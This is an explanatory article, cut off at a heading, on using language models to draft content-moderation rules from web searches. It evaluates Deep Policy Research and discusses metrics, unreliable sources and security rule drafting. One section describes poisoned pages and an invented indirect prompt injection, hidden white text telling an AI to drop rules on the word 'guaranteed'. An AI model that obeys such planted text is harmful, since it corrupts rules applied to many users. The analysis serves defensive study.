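# Drafting AI safety rules from web pages: unreliable sources, poisoned sources and how to filter and weigh them

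## What safety rules are and why they are drafted from web pages

A safety rule is a written statement of what an AI system or a moderation filter must allow, block or escalate to a person. Social media platforms, advertising networks and companies that run chatbots keep these rules in documents they usually call policies. All the safety rules for one domain, such as financial advertising or self-harm, make up a rule set. Specialists have mostly written rule sets by hand. In a newer approach, a language model (the drafting model) searches the web, reads what it finds and writes the rules. Wu, Liu and colleagues built one such system, Deep Policy Research, and describe it in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026). Rules drafted this way inherit the faults of the pages they are based on, and almost anybody can publish a web page.

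### One rule at work

One rule that Deep Policy Research drafted forbids financial advertisers from using words like "guaranteed", "stable", "certain" or "secured" to suggest that an investment carries little or no risk, unless the risk really is low.

A second language model, the reader model, applies the rule. The moderation system puts the whole rule set and the advertisement in the reader model's prompt and asks for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose an advertisement offers a property bond with "guaranteed 12% a year". "Guaranteed" is on the list, and a property bond at 12% is not a low-risk investment, so the correct verdict is "unsafe". An advertisement for a government-insured savings account with "guaranteed 3%" contains the same word but should pass, because the condition at the end of the rule exempts products that really are low risk.

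In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named the practice of making the guidelines themselves part of the prompt. Under the older method, engineers train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples and never give it the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI released for the newer method. The model takes a policy and a piece of content as input, and a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

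*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested how much a model's verdict depends on the text of the rules by deleting some or all of them. Without any rules, the three models tested judged nearly everything "safe". In a second test, the researchers deleted only the rule that an unsafe conversation had broken, so that "safe" became the right answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version of it that reasons at length before answering switched in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, switched in only 36%. In the remaining cases, the verdict depended on something other than the deleted rule, probably a general notion of harm left over from training.

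Exceptions make rules harder for the reader model to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when some rules modified others. This test is much stricter than asking whether a conversation is "safe" or "unsafe", but the results suggest that a reader model will sometimes misapply even a well-written rule.

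### Why organisations want to automate the drafting

Rule sets are long, and the length has a purpose. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies and found 3,014 at Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta. When they gave reader models only short definitions of each kind of harm, the models flagged far more Bluesky posts than human annotators did. When they added detailed enforcement rules, the models flagged roughly half as many posts as before, and their accuracy scores improved by up to 25%.

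Writing rules in that kind of detail takes expert time. The advertising company Taboola, whose staff worked on Deep Policy Research, supplied some expert-written rules for comparison. One forbids images of catastrophic scenes but permits coffins, urns and tombstones. Another allows a badly damaged car if the people in the picture have only minor injuries and the scene suggests little harm. The second rule was probably written after someone had to decide about such a picture. Rules also need updating as new cases arise and the law changes. Google made 35 policy updates in 2025, or about one every ten days, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*.

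Putting rules in the prompt has made this bottleneck more visible. A company can now change its moderation by editing a sentence, so the slow part is deciding what the sentence should say. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that specialists from several disciplines still have to write the new text, evaluate it and try it out. Writing rules for a model to read has also become a skill of its own, and OpenAI and ROOST, its partner in open safety tools, have published a guide to it, the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

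Neumann and colleagues object to handing too much of this over to language models and conclude that models should only assist human decisions. Moderators argue about hard cases, communities revise their norms and users appeal, and a model cannot take responsibility for any of it. Their objection is to using models to apply rules, but it seems stronger when a model also writes them, since the people who used to argue over the draft may no longer be involved. The objection still allows a machine-written draft that people debate and amend.

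The web is the obvious source for a model drafting safety rules, because regulators and platforms publish their rules there. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test set for moderation models, takes its rules from the public guidelines of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Deep Policy Research drew on Wikipedia, scholarly articles, government documents and assorted posts, and for advertising it relied heavily on marketing websites.

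The rule about "guaranteed" came from a respectable source, *Misleading advertising of investment products*, a page that New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority last updated in October 2021. The passage advises investors to ask themselves what an advertisement implies about risk and to bear in mind that such words can mislead. The drafting model turned this advice into a prohibition on advertisers. Britain does have a prohibition, in *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. It says a firm should not describe a feature of a product as "guaranteed", "protected" or "secure" unless certain conditions are met. The drafted rule is therefore close to actual regulation, but it is unclear which country's rule it is.

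### Fixed collections and the open web

Drafting rules from web pages relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and a model answers or writes from them. The program starts with a query, such as "misleading words in investment advertising". A search component compares the query with a store of documents and ranks the closest matches. The program then copies the top few, or extracts from them, into the model's prompt beside the instructions. The model receives the instructions and documents as one stream of text, with at most some markers to separate them.

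A search agent is a model that runs its own searches and writes from the results. A deep-research agent repeats this over many rounds, using what it has read to decide what to search for next.

The store can be a fixed collection that somebody has chosen. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, the model receives one official policy document and must extract its prohibitions, so it doesn't have to decide which source to trust. *SAGE* (2026) tests research agents on collections of up to 50,000 scientific papers per field. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), human annotators selected and verified the documents, partly because live search results change, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

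No curator has selected the pages on the open web. A drafting model typically sends its query to a commercial search engine and gets back ranked pages or short extracts, as the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes. The organisation that wants the rules doesn't control who writes the pages or how they are ranked, and a page may change by next month. Some results will be user-generated content, meaning pages such as forums and wikis that the public can add text to. But searching the web also lets the model find a regulatory notice published last week, or a description of a form of abuse that no curator has heard of yet.

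The difference also affects how to read the research. Many experiments on bad sources use fixed collections, and most ask a model to answer questions. Placing a bad document directly in the collection shows what the model does with it, but not whether a search engine would have returned it.

### Why a bad source does more damage in a rule

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer because it read a bad page, the answer reaches one person, who knows the question, may see a link to the page and can ask again. A wrong rule stays in the rule set until somebody removes it, and the reader model applies it to every later case, so the mistakes all run in the same direction. The advertiser whose savings account disappears from the site doesn't know that a marketing blog influenced the rule.

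The number of cases can be enormous. Google restricted 273.4 million advertisements under its financial services policies in 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. That could still mean up to 100 million mistakes for every hundred billion pieces. Meta therefore estimates the number of items wrongly removed, which it defines in *False Positive Volume*, as well as the percentage.

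An organisation can read and test a rule before it affects anyone, whereas a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user. How much this advantage helps depends on how well the organisation reviews its rules.

### Two errors and how to count them

A rule can fail by blocking harmless content or by letting harmful content through. The rule about "guaranteed" would block the insured savings account if it lost its closing condition, and it would allow the property bond if it exempted any advertisement with a risk notice in small print.

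The counts below are invented. They describe 1,000 financial advertisements, 100 of them harmful, under the rule with and without its low-risk condition.

| Rule in force | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 |
| Without the condition | 70 | 30 | 110 | 790 |

Precision is the share of blocked items that deserved blocking. With the condition it is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocked, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

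F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the condition, F1 is 0.67. Without it, recall rises to 0.70 because the reader model no longer has to judge how risky a product is, but precision drops to 0.39 and F1 to 0.50. Researchers prefer F1 to the share of correct verdicts because harmful items are rare, so a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 900 of these 1,000 advertisements.

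F1 weights precision and recall equally, but an organisation may care more about one than the other. Majumdar and colleagues found that, on 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts, the platform's own moderation flagged nothing wrongly but missed most of the posts that annotators considered unsafe (precision 1.00, recall 0.12, F1 0.22). The best reader model, Gemini 3.5, had a higher F1 of 0.60, but nearly half of its flags were mistaken (precision 0.55, recall 0.67). Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrongful flag is. Annotators judged only 2.7% of the posts unsafe, so a handful of posts can change these scores noticeably.

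Large platforms publish precision more readily than recall. Meta reports precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Reviewers measure this by re-examining samples of the content Meta has acted on, a method Meta describes in *Precision*. These samples can't be used to measure recall because they leave out the violations Meta missed, which are among the posts that stayed up.

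### Low-quality pages, poisoned pages and injected instructions

A web page can make a rule worse by accident or because someone wrote it to do so, and the methods for catching these two kinds of page differ. The examples here are invented, and all concern the rule about "guaranteed".

A low-quality page is wrong, outdated, irrelevant or unsupported, but nobody wrote it to mislead the system. For example, a marketing blogger might summarise the regulations from memory and write that financial advertisers may never use the word "guaranteed". If the drafting model copies this claim, the rule loses its low-risk condition and the filter starts to block ads for insured savings accounts.

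A poisoned page is one that an attacker has written or altered to make a model that reads it produce the output the attacker wants. For example, a seller of risky property bonds might publish what looks like a compliance guide and claim in it that the word "guaranteed" is acceptable wherever a risk notice appears. If the model drafting the rules relies on that claim, it will write the exemption into them.

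Indirect prompt injection is text in a retrieved document that the model follows as an instruction. The bond seller could post an accurate summary of the regulations and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system to leave out rules about the word "guaranteed". The attack needs no false claim about advertising and works if the model fails to distinguish its operator's instructions from the text it retrieves. A page with such an instruction is also a poisoned page, but many poisoned pages contain no instructions. Poisoning and prompt injection both belong to the field of adversarial machine learning, for which the US standards agency NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy and common terminology.

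Unreliable and poisoned pages can be hard to tell apart in practice. The careless blog and the fake compliance guide might be almost identical word for word, and a drafting model cannot observe the difference in their authors' intentions. A filter that searches for hidden commands could catch the white text but still pass the fake guide, which contains only claims.

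## Drafting a rule set from web search, step by step

Deep Policy Research starts from a one-sentence definition of the domain, written by a person. For financial advertising, Wu and colleagues defined the domain as advertisements that make "extreme or misleading financial claims, guarantees, or unrealistic outcomes" about cost, savings, income or risk. The system then searches the web, extracts rules, sorts them into sections and returns a finished rule set. Earlier attempts used language models for less of this work. In 2023, for example, OpenAI had GPT-4 look for ambiguities in guidelines that people had drafted and suggest clarifications.

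The researchers, from UCLA and Taboola, deliberately kept the design simple, with web search as the only tool. The main experiments used Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the drafting model and Google as the search engine. The system runs for three rounds, and in each round it writes queries, extracts rules from the results and reorganises everything it has collected.

### Writing the queries

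At the start of each round, the drafting model receives the definition and a summary of the rules collected so far. It writes Google queries aimed at whatever the rules don't yet cover. In the first round there are no rules, so the model works from the definition alone.

The model may search for a particular type of source. For the financial domain, it could search for "regulator guidance misleading words investment advertising" (an invented example). The published prompts mention types of source only at this step, and the stated reason is to find relevant pages. They don't instruct the model to prefer a regulator to a marketing blog.

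The system collects the top results for each query, but Wu and colleagues don't state how many, and it is unclear how much of each page the model reads. Their description of the method mentions titles, addresses and snippets (the short extracts a search engine shows under each result), but the prompt for extracting rules takes a chunk of a web page. The difference matters because a snippet can end before the sentence that limits a claim. If the extract from the regulator's page had stopped after the list of misleading words, the rule about "guaranteed" might have lost its exemption for low-risk investments.

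### From a passage to a rule

For each passage, the drafting model returns a list of rules, each with an exact supporting quotation. It is instructed to derive the rules directly from the passage, make them specific and include any edge cases the passage mentions. The rule about "guaranteed", for example, keeps all four words from the New Zealand regulator's page and the condition about risk.

Asking for a quotation is a sensible precaution because a program can check whether the quoted words appear on the page and catch any the model made up. Wu and colleagues don't mention running such a check. A genuine quotation proves only that somebody published those words. The claim may still be false, or the rule may go beyond the quotation.

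The drafting model then scores each candidate rule for relevance from 0 to 10, and the system filters the rules by score. A rule should score low if it is only broadly related to the domain, uninformative or in the wrong format. The criteria don't include accuracy. A rule based on the careless blogger's absolute ban on the word "guaranteed" would probably score as well as the correct rule, since both are specific and on topic.

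After scoring, the model merges similar rules. It must list the rules it combined and write a replacement that keeps all their information. This works well for duplicates but could go wrong when similar rules disagree. If the system had found both the regulator's conditional advice and the blogger's ban, the merged rule might forbid the word entirely in one sentence and allow it for low-risk products in the next, leaving the reader model with contradictory instructions.

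The drafted rules also often read like descriptions. According to Wu and colleagues, each rule specifies a condition and a moderation decision, but the published prompts describe the task as building a "knowledge base", and the extraction prompt never mentions a decision. For example, according to one drafted rule, an exploitative advertisement may be one that exploits a dead celebrity's image to make money. The closest rule by Taboola's experts forbids images of known personalities who died in the last six months. A reader model needs a name and a date of death to apply the experts' rule, but it has to work out what counts as exploitation to apply the drafted one.

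### Sorting the rules and starting again

The system adds each round's rules to the ones it already has:

P_i = P_(i−1) ∪ R_i

P_i is the rule set after round i, R_i is the set of new rules from that round, and ∪ means the union of two sets, which contains everything in either of them. P_0 is the one-sentence definition. After three rounds, the rule set contains the definition and the rules in R_1, R_2 and R_3.

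To organise the rules, the drafting model writes a keyphrase for each one. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the keyphrases into 20 clusters. It assigns each keyphrase to the nearest cluster, recalculates the centre of every cluster and repeats until the clusters settle. The drafting model gives each cluster a title and a short summary, and merges clusters whose titles mean the same thing. The rule about "guaranteed" might get the keyphrase "words implying low risk" and end up in a section called "Claims about investment risk". (Both are invented, because Wu and colleagues published only the passage and the finished rule.)

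The result is an indexed document that people can read and the reader model can use. The drafting model also uses it to identify which topics the rules already cover, so that the next round of queries can target the gaps.

This design helps the system find new topics but makes it poor at correcting its own rules. Once it has a rule about the word "guaranteed", right or wrong, it is unlikely to search for that topic again. Even if a later page contradicted the rule, taking the union wouldn't remove it. In a five-round test on harassment, the system found over 74% of its final rules in the first round, and the number of clusters grew by only 8% after the second. Wu and colleagues concluded that three rounds were enough. The same figures suggest that most of a rule set depends on the first few searches, when the drafting model has the least information about the domain.

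### Where the system loses track of its sources

Wu and colleagues write that when rules conflict, the drafting model gives priority to those supported by several sources or by better ones. The model could do this only if its input included the source of each rule. The table shows the model's input at each step, based on the published prompts.

| Step | What the drafting model receives | What it returns |
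|---|---|---|
| Write queries | Definition, summary of the rule set | Google queries |
| Extract rules | Definition, passage from a page | Rules, each with a quotation |
| Score relevance | Definition, one rule | A number from 0 to 10 |
| Merge rules | Definition, list of rules | Merged rules, with the originals |
| Choose a keyphrase | Definition, one rule | One keyphrase |
| Describe a section | Definition, rules in the section | A summary and, from a separate prompt, a title |
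| Merge sections | Definition, section titles | A shorter list of titles |

Information about the source is lost after extraction because the prompts for scoring and merging have no place for a page's address, publisher, date or quality rating. They also leave out the supporting quotation, so the model can't check whether a rule matches the text it came from. When the model merges two rules about "guaranteed", the prompt doesn't show that one came from a financial regulator and the other from a blog. None of the eight published prompts includes instructions for handling conflicting rules.

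The system must store some information about sources, because Wu and colleagues print several rules beside the pages they came from. The merging step returns both the original rules and the new one, so a program could trace a merged rule back to its pages and count them. The released code may do this outside the prompts. Anyone relying on the preference for better sources should check whether the code implements it and how the program decides which sources are better, since the paper gives no criteria.

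### Results on text moderation

Wu and colleagues judged a rule set by how well a reader model performed with it in the prompt. They changed only the rules and kept the reader model and test cases the same. Their first test used five domains from OpenAI's undesired content benchmark, a public collection of texts labeled for different kinds of harm. The reader models were two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

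The researchers used F1 scores to compare the drafted rules with the one-sentence definition alone. They also gave the definition to OpenAI's deep-research agent, running on GPT-5.1, and tested the rules it produced the same way.

| Reader model and rules | Sexual | Hate | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, definition only | 0.916 | 0.757 | 0.658 | 0.640 | 0.788 | 0.752 |
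| Llama, OpenAI's agent | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.738 | 0.683 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| Llama, Deep Policy Research | 0.910 | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.683 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Qwen, definition only | 0.939 | 0.817 | 0.782 | 0.670 | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| Qwen, OpenAI's agent | 0.919 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| Qwen, Deep Policy Research | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.752 | 0.860 | 0.831 |

The drafted rules raised the average from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen. When given six labelled examples instead of rules, the reader models scored lower (0.707 and 0.741) than with the definition alone.

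Wu and colleagues claim an improvement in every domain with both reader models, but their figures show one in only eight of the ten cases. The drafted rules scored slightly lower than the definition on sexual content with Llama (0.910 against 0.916) and on hate with Qwen (0.811 against 0.817). These differences are tiny, but the gains are very uneven. Qwen's score rose by 0.082 on harassment, which accounts for over three-quarters of its total gain. Its average gain in the other four domains was 0.006, which is hardly enough to justify using a research system. Llama's gains were more evenly spread, at between 0.043 and 0.059 in every domain except sexual content.

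This may be because the rules help most where the definition is vaguest. The benchmark defines harassment as content that someone could use to "torment or annoy" people, which could cover almost anything unpleasant. The rules had less room to improve the reader models' scores on sexual content, which were already above 0.9 with the definition alone.

Deep Policy Research also scored higher on average than OpenAI's agent, although it used a much weaker drafting model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of their system, which forces the model to write short rules and organise them. With Llama, however, the entire advantage came from sexual content, where the score with the OpenAI agent's rules fell to 0.828. The two systems were practically level across the other four domains. The case for the structure is stronger with Qwen, where Deep Policy Research was ahead in four of the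 five domains.

With Qwen, the OpenAI agent's rules also did worse than the bare definition. A small model reading the rules can evidently do worse with a longer document, even one that a capable system researched. The layout of the rules may matter too. In a separate test on harassment, Llama did best when the rules had section headings, while Qwen did about equally well with a plain list.

### Results on advertising

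The second test was closer to real use. Taboola supplied its own expert-written policy and a set of advertisements, each with a text and a thumbnail image. Wu and colleagues replaced one section of the policy at a time and left the others in place. The reader model was GPT-4o. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the reported F1 score when the reader model gave one verdict per advertisement, and the second is the score using the majority of ten verdicts.

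| Domain | No section | Definition only | Drafted rules | Drafted rules, shortened | Experts' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.714 / 0.727 | 0.701 / 0.701 | 0.727 / 0.740 | 0.701 / 0.779 | 0.740 / 0.779 |
| Finance claims | 0.500 / 0.509 | 0.553 / 0.544 | 0.597 / 0.597 | 0.588 / 0.614 | 0.833 / 0.877 |
| Exploitative | 0.793 / 0.782 | 0.839 / 0.885 | 0.908 / 0.920 | 0.874 / 0.908 | 0.920 / 0.908 |
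| Offensive | 0.714 / 0.786 | 0.679 / 0.786 | 0.786 / 0.821 | 0.821 / 0.821 | 0.893 / 0.964 |

With one verdict per advertisement, the average score was 0.68 without the section, 0.75 with the drafted rules and 0.85 with the experts' rules. The drafted rules therefore gave a little under half of the improvement that the experts' rules gave. The system did best on exploitative advertisements, where the drafted and expert rules were almost equally good.

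The drafted rules did worst on finance claims, the domain of the rule about "guaranteed". They scored 0.597, against 0.833 for the experts' rules and 0.553 for the definition alone. Public guidance on financial advertising is plentiful, but Wu and colleagues explain that Taboola's decisions depend on its own compliance language and on detailed patterns of disclaimers, which are hard to find on the open web. If they are right, better web pages would close only part of the gap, because the missing rules are internal to the company.

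On misrepresentation, the drafted rules reached 98% of the experts' performance in the single-verdict test (0.727 against 0.740) and 95% under majority voting (0.740 against 0.779). Wu and colleagues misreport the 98% as the majority-voting result. Neither percentage is strong evidence for the drafted rules, because GPT-4o reached 96% of the experts' single-verdict score with the whole section missing.

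The test sets also seem to have been very small. To three decimal places, the scores for offensive advertisements are all whole numbers divided by 28, those for misrepresentation are whole numbers divided by 77, and those for exploitative advertisements are whole numbers divided by 87. F1 scores wouldn't normally share a denominator, so the table probably reports the share of correct verdicts on test sets of those sizes. In that case, the difference between 0.727 and 0.740 on misrepresentation is a single advertisement, and the gap between the drafted and expert rules on offensive content is three. The gap on finance claims is too wide to come from chance differences on a few advertisements.

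The effect of shortening the rules is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues suggest that shorter versions lose rare qualifications that matter in borderline cases. Consistent with this, single-verdict scores fell in three domains. Under majority voting, however, the shortened rules did better in two domains, the same in one and slightly worse in one.

These tests provide no evidence of how well the system resists an attack. Wu and colleagues planted no poisoned pages, and probably nobody else was trying to mislead a little-known research system. The scores also can't reveal every mistaken rule. A rule that lacked a necessary exemption would lower the score only if the test set contained an advertisement to which the exemption applied.

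### Other systems that draft rules

Most other systems start from a document someone has already chosen. In *BabelSafe*, the model that extracts prohibitions from an official policy is told not to paraphrase or generalise. The drafting model in Deep Policy Research has much more freedom, and Wu and colleagues observe that it rephrases and abstracts a great deal. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes another system that checks AI agents' actions against explicit policies.

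The systems most similar to Deep Policy Research are in computer security. Security teams write detection rules, which are patterns that a monitoring program looks for in logs or network traffic. Much of the information they need is in threat reports, in which security companies describe how particular attackers work. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSigma, a system that turns these reports into detection rules written in Sigma, a common format.

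AutoSigma first extracts the attackers, tools and software vulnerabilities that a report mentions. It looks these up in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and in MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attack techniques. It then breaks the attack into steps and searches a public repository for rules that resemble each step. One language model adapts the closest rule, and another criticises the result and sends it back for revision, up to five times.

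Starting from an existing rule gives AutoSigma an advantage over Deep Policy Research, because people have already vetted the text that the model adapts. But AutoSigma depends just as much on its sources being truthful. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues assume that the reports are authentic, that nobody has manipulated them and that the reference works are correct. This may be reasonable for a report from a major security company, but it is less so for the blog posts and informal notes that the system also takes as input. The model that criticises the drafts wouldn't help much, because it checks whether a rule fits the described attack and would therefore approve a rule that fits an attack that never happened.

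Two earlier systems, LLMCloudHunter and IntelEX, also turn threat reports into Sigma rules. According to Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, LLMCloudHunter does not validate its rules and needs well-organised reports, while IntelEX uses only what the report contains. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) surveys systems that start from other material. RuleXploit works from the code of an attack, then tests its rules on attack traffic and repairs them. RuleForge works from the templates of an open-source vulnerability scanner.

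Drafting rules is hard even from curated reports. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 37 reports and detection references by Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk. Agents had to find the relevant report, explore recorded logs and write a working rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 model configurations, scoring 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1. It earned 0.372 of the 0.65 points available for the rule. The agents had no internet access, so the lost points reflect the difficulty of the work rather than unreliable websites.

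*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes Encore, a system that writes detection rules without a language model. Encore starts from published programs that demonstrate how to exploit a vulnerability. It analyses each one without running it, works out what traces the attack would leave on the target and turns them into rules. The rules detected attacks on 43 of 45 vulnerabilities. For 12 of these, they detected the exploit itself and raised no false alarms on 27,081 harmless requests. For the other 31, they only detected requests to the vulnerable part of the software, which gave an analyst a lead to investigate.

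Shoaib and colleagues also show that open sources can be faster than authoritative ones. In 33 cases, somebody published a demonstration program before the first detection rule appeared, by a median of 22 days. Defenders who waited for an authoritative source would have had no rule for about three weeks. But taking everything from an open source causes false alarms. The researchers tried a simpler method that turned every fixed piece of text in the programs into a rule, and those rules flagged 676 legitimate requests. A model drafting rules from web pages has a similar problem, because a usable rule may be surrounded by examples, opinions and advertising.

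A hidden instruction in a demonstration program would have no effect on Encore, which contains no language model to follow it. A fake program could still lead Encore to produce a useless rule, but security teams can test a detection rule by replaying recorded attacks and ordinary traffic. Testing is harder for moderation teams, because people must first agree on which posts or advertisements are harmful.

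In *AgentSpec* (2025) and *AIR* (2026), a language model writes safety rules for AI agents without reading any web pages. It works from a description of the agent, its tools and three sample rules written by developers. Some of the rules in AgentSpec were too rigid when the requirements were vague. In AIR, GPT-5 wrote some rules that fitted the examples too closely and others that were too abstract to apply. Deep Policy Research could make the same mistakes even if its sources were reliable.

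## How unreliable pages damage rules when nobody is attacking

Wu and colleagues print 13 of their drafted rules beside the passages they were drawn from, mainly to show how close the system comes to expert work. Nobody seems to have tampered with the pages, and most of the passages look accurate. Several of the rules would still mislead a reader model, because the drafting model used passages for a different purpose than the one they were written for.

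### True remarks that make useless tests

For sexual content, the system found a 2018 article in *The Daily Texan*, a student newspaper. According to the article, a study found that sex offenders used fewer words like "I" and "my", and more words like "you" and "your", than decoys (presumably people posing as potential victims). The drafting model turned this into a rule that messages about sexual content often contain fewer first-person pronouns and more second-person ones.

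The finding may be sound, but it compares two groups of people in one kind of conversation, not sexual messages with other messages. Recipes, parking notices and most advertisements address the reader as "you" and never say "I", so they would fit the rule, while an explicit first-person story wouldn't. Turning the finding into a test would require knowing how common the pattern is in harmless text, which a newspaper had no reason to report.

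One of the self-harm rules came from a press release by US senator Michael Bennet, which describes how researchers got Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to tell a child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from Child Protective Services. The drafted rule is that messages related to self-harm may include instructions for concealing injuries. The passage appears to be about a child someone else had hurt, though the rule may still be useful because people who harm themselves often hide it. A reader model that applied the rule literally could flag a tutorial on covering an old scar with make-up. The original case, hiding possible abuse from social workers, is now filed under self-harm, where nobody maintaining a rule set on child abuse would look for it.

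The violence rules include one from a website about cultural differences, whose author objects to phrases like "bite the bullet" and "kill two birds with one stone". The rule drafted from it is that messages related to violence may contain idioms that seem innocuous but desensitise people to violence. The domain is defined as content that promotes or glorifies violence, or celebrates suffering, but this rule extends it to everyday speech on the basis of one writer's opinion about vocabulary.

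A reader model may ignore rules like these. Scores on sexual content, for example, hardly moved when the drafted rules replaced the one-sentence definition. But odd rules are much more common in some domains than in others. Three senior content reviewers rated each rule from 0 to 2 for clarity and for relevance to its domain. Wu and colleagues call the fraction of zeros small, which is true for harassment, where the reviewers gave zeros in 7 of 207 ratings for clarity and 9 for relevance. For self-harm, however, they gave zeros in 44 of 125 ratings for clarity and 37 for relevance.

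The type of source may explain part of the difference. The published harassment rule came from a glossary in PEN America's guide to online harassment, which defines "dog whistling" as using coded words that are abusive or that signal others to attack someone. A definition of abuse is already close to a rule, so the drafting model did not have to invent much.

### Descriptions that become prohibitions

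For the text domains, Deep Policy Research relied more on formal articles that define their terms. Many of its advertising rules came from marketing websites, which often publish lists of shocking or controversial campaigns. The writers choose campaigns that people talked about, and they report the controversy but seldom say whether any advertising network refused to run the advertisement.

One page on shock advertising mentioned that the animal rights group PETA often shows animals being slaughtered or abused in factory farms. The drafting model concluded from this that exploitative advertisements may use graphic imagery of animal cruelty to promote a message or product. In a rule set, a sentence like this works as a ban that could cover an animal shelter's appeal for donations. Taboola's experts forbid "gory or repulsive images", which would block the worst pictures because of how they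 look but still allow ads about animal cruelty.

Another page described billboards for the dating app Bumble that read, "Thou shalt not give up on dating and become a nun". The quoted passage mentions outrage online but not who was outraged or why. The drafting model supplied its own reason, writing that religious references can be offensive if people see them as mocking or disrespectful. The result is reasonable, since Taboola has a similar rule against religious insensitivity, but the evidence for it is one unexplained controversy.

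The marketing agency Single Grain illustrated false advertising with a moisturiser that claims "90% of users experienced fewer wrinkles". From this the drafting model derived a rule that advertisements may mislead by quoting high percentages based on biased or incomplete data. The reader model receives only the advertisement, so it can't check the data, and an honest advertiser with a good trial might also quote a high percentage. In 153 ratings of the rules on misrepresentation, reviewers judged a rule probably irrelevant to Taboola's own needs 53 times and directly relevant only 49 times.

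The extraction prompt probably contributes to this. It doesn't mention the option of returning no rules or include an instruction to check whether the passage states a standard, reports an event or gives an opinion. The rule about "guaranteed" was produced the same way and turned out well only because real regulators have similar bans.

### Rules from another country or another year

Wu and colleagues identify the source of the rule about "guaranteed" only as "FMA", an abbreviation that the financial regulators of New Zealand, Austria and Liechtenstein all use. A drafting model that reads only a chunk of the page could easily miss the country, because its name may appear only in the site's header or address.

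A rule set can combine rules that are each correct somewhere but conflict with each other. In an invented example, one country requires a risk warning on cryptocurrency advertisements, and another bans such advertisements to the general public. If the drafting model records both rules without the countries, the reader model has to choose between them for every cryptocurrency advertisement, with no basis for the choice.

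Old pages cause the same problem. A page about financial advertising can stay online for years after the regulations change, and its wording may not look dated. A drafted rule that treats deposits as low-risk up to the sum the government insured in 2021 becomes wrong when the government changes the limit. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of their rules came from foreign or outdated pages, and they didn't design their tests to find out.

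### One claim on many pages

Deep Policy Research's stated preference for rules with several sources makes sense only if the sources are independent. If three websites have copied the careless blogger's absolute ban on the word "guaranteed", the ban will look better supported than the regulator's conditional advice because it appears in four sources instead of one.

Content farms publish cheap, keyword-stuffed articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. They are likely to copy from each other, because research costs money. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated how often ordinary searches return these sites. They had GPT-4.1 write a plausible query for each of 1,000 fictional people and collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 then flagged 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) as probable content farms or similar sites. At that rate, a drafting system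 that read 300 results would take in about 13 from such sites.

The rate for rule drafting could be different. Queries about regulation probably return more official pages than everyday questions do, and queries about advertising return more marketing. GPT-4.1 also checked pages for signs such as shallow content, heavy advertising and missing sources. It could have passed a tidy, footnoted page that made a wrong claim, so 4.3% is not an estimate of the share of pages with false claims.

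Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without Google search. Turning search on changed 46 of the answers. In most of these cases the model became more accepting of a risky treatment, often after reading anecdotal blogs. A drafting model with the same tendency would write rules that were too lenient, for instance by listing an unproven remedy among the treatments that advertisers may promote.

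The figure of 46 may overstate the problem, because the researchers favoured obscure and unsettled questions, which are more likely to lead to poor sources. Some answers might also have changed if the model had answered the same question twice without searching, and the published setup includes no such comparison. But the figure may also miss some damage, because it is based on yes-or-no answers, and a page could alter the conditions or exceptions in a rule without reversing its basic verdict.

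### Official documents with false sources

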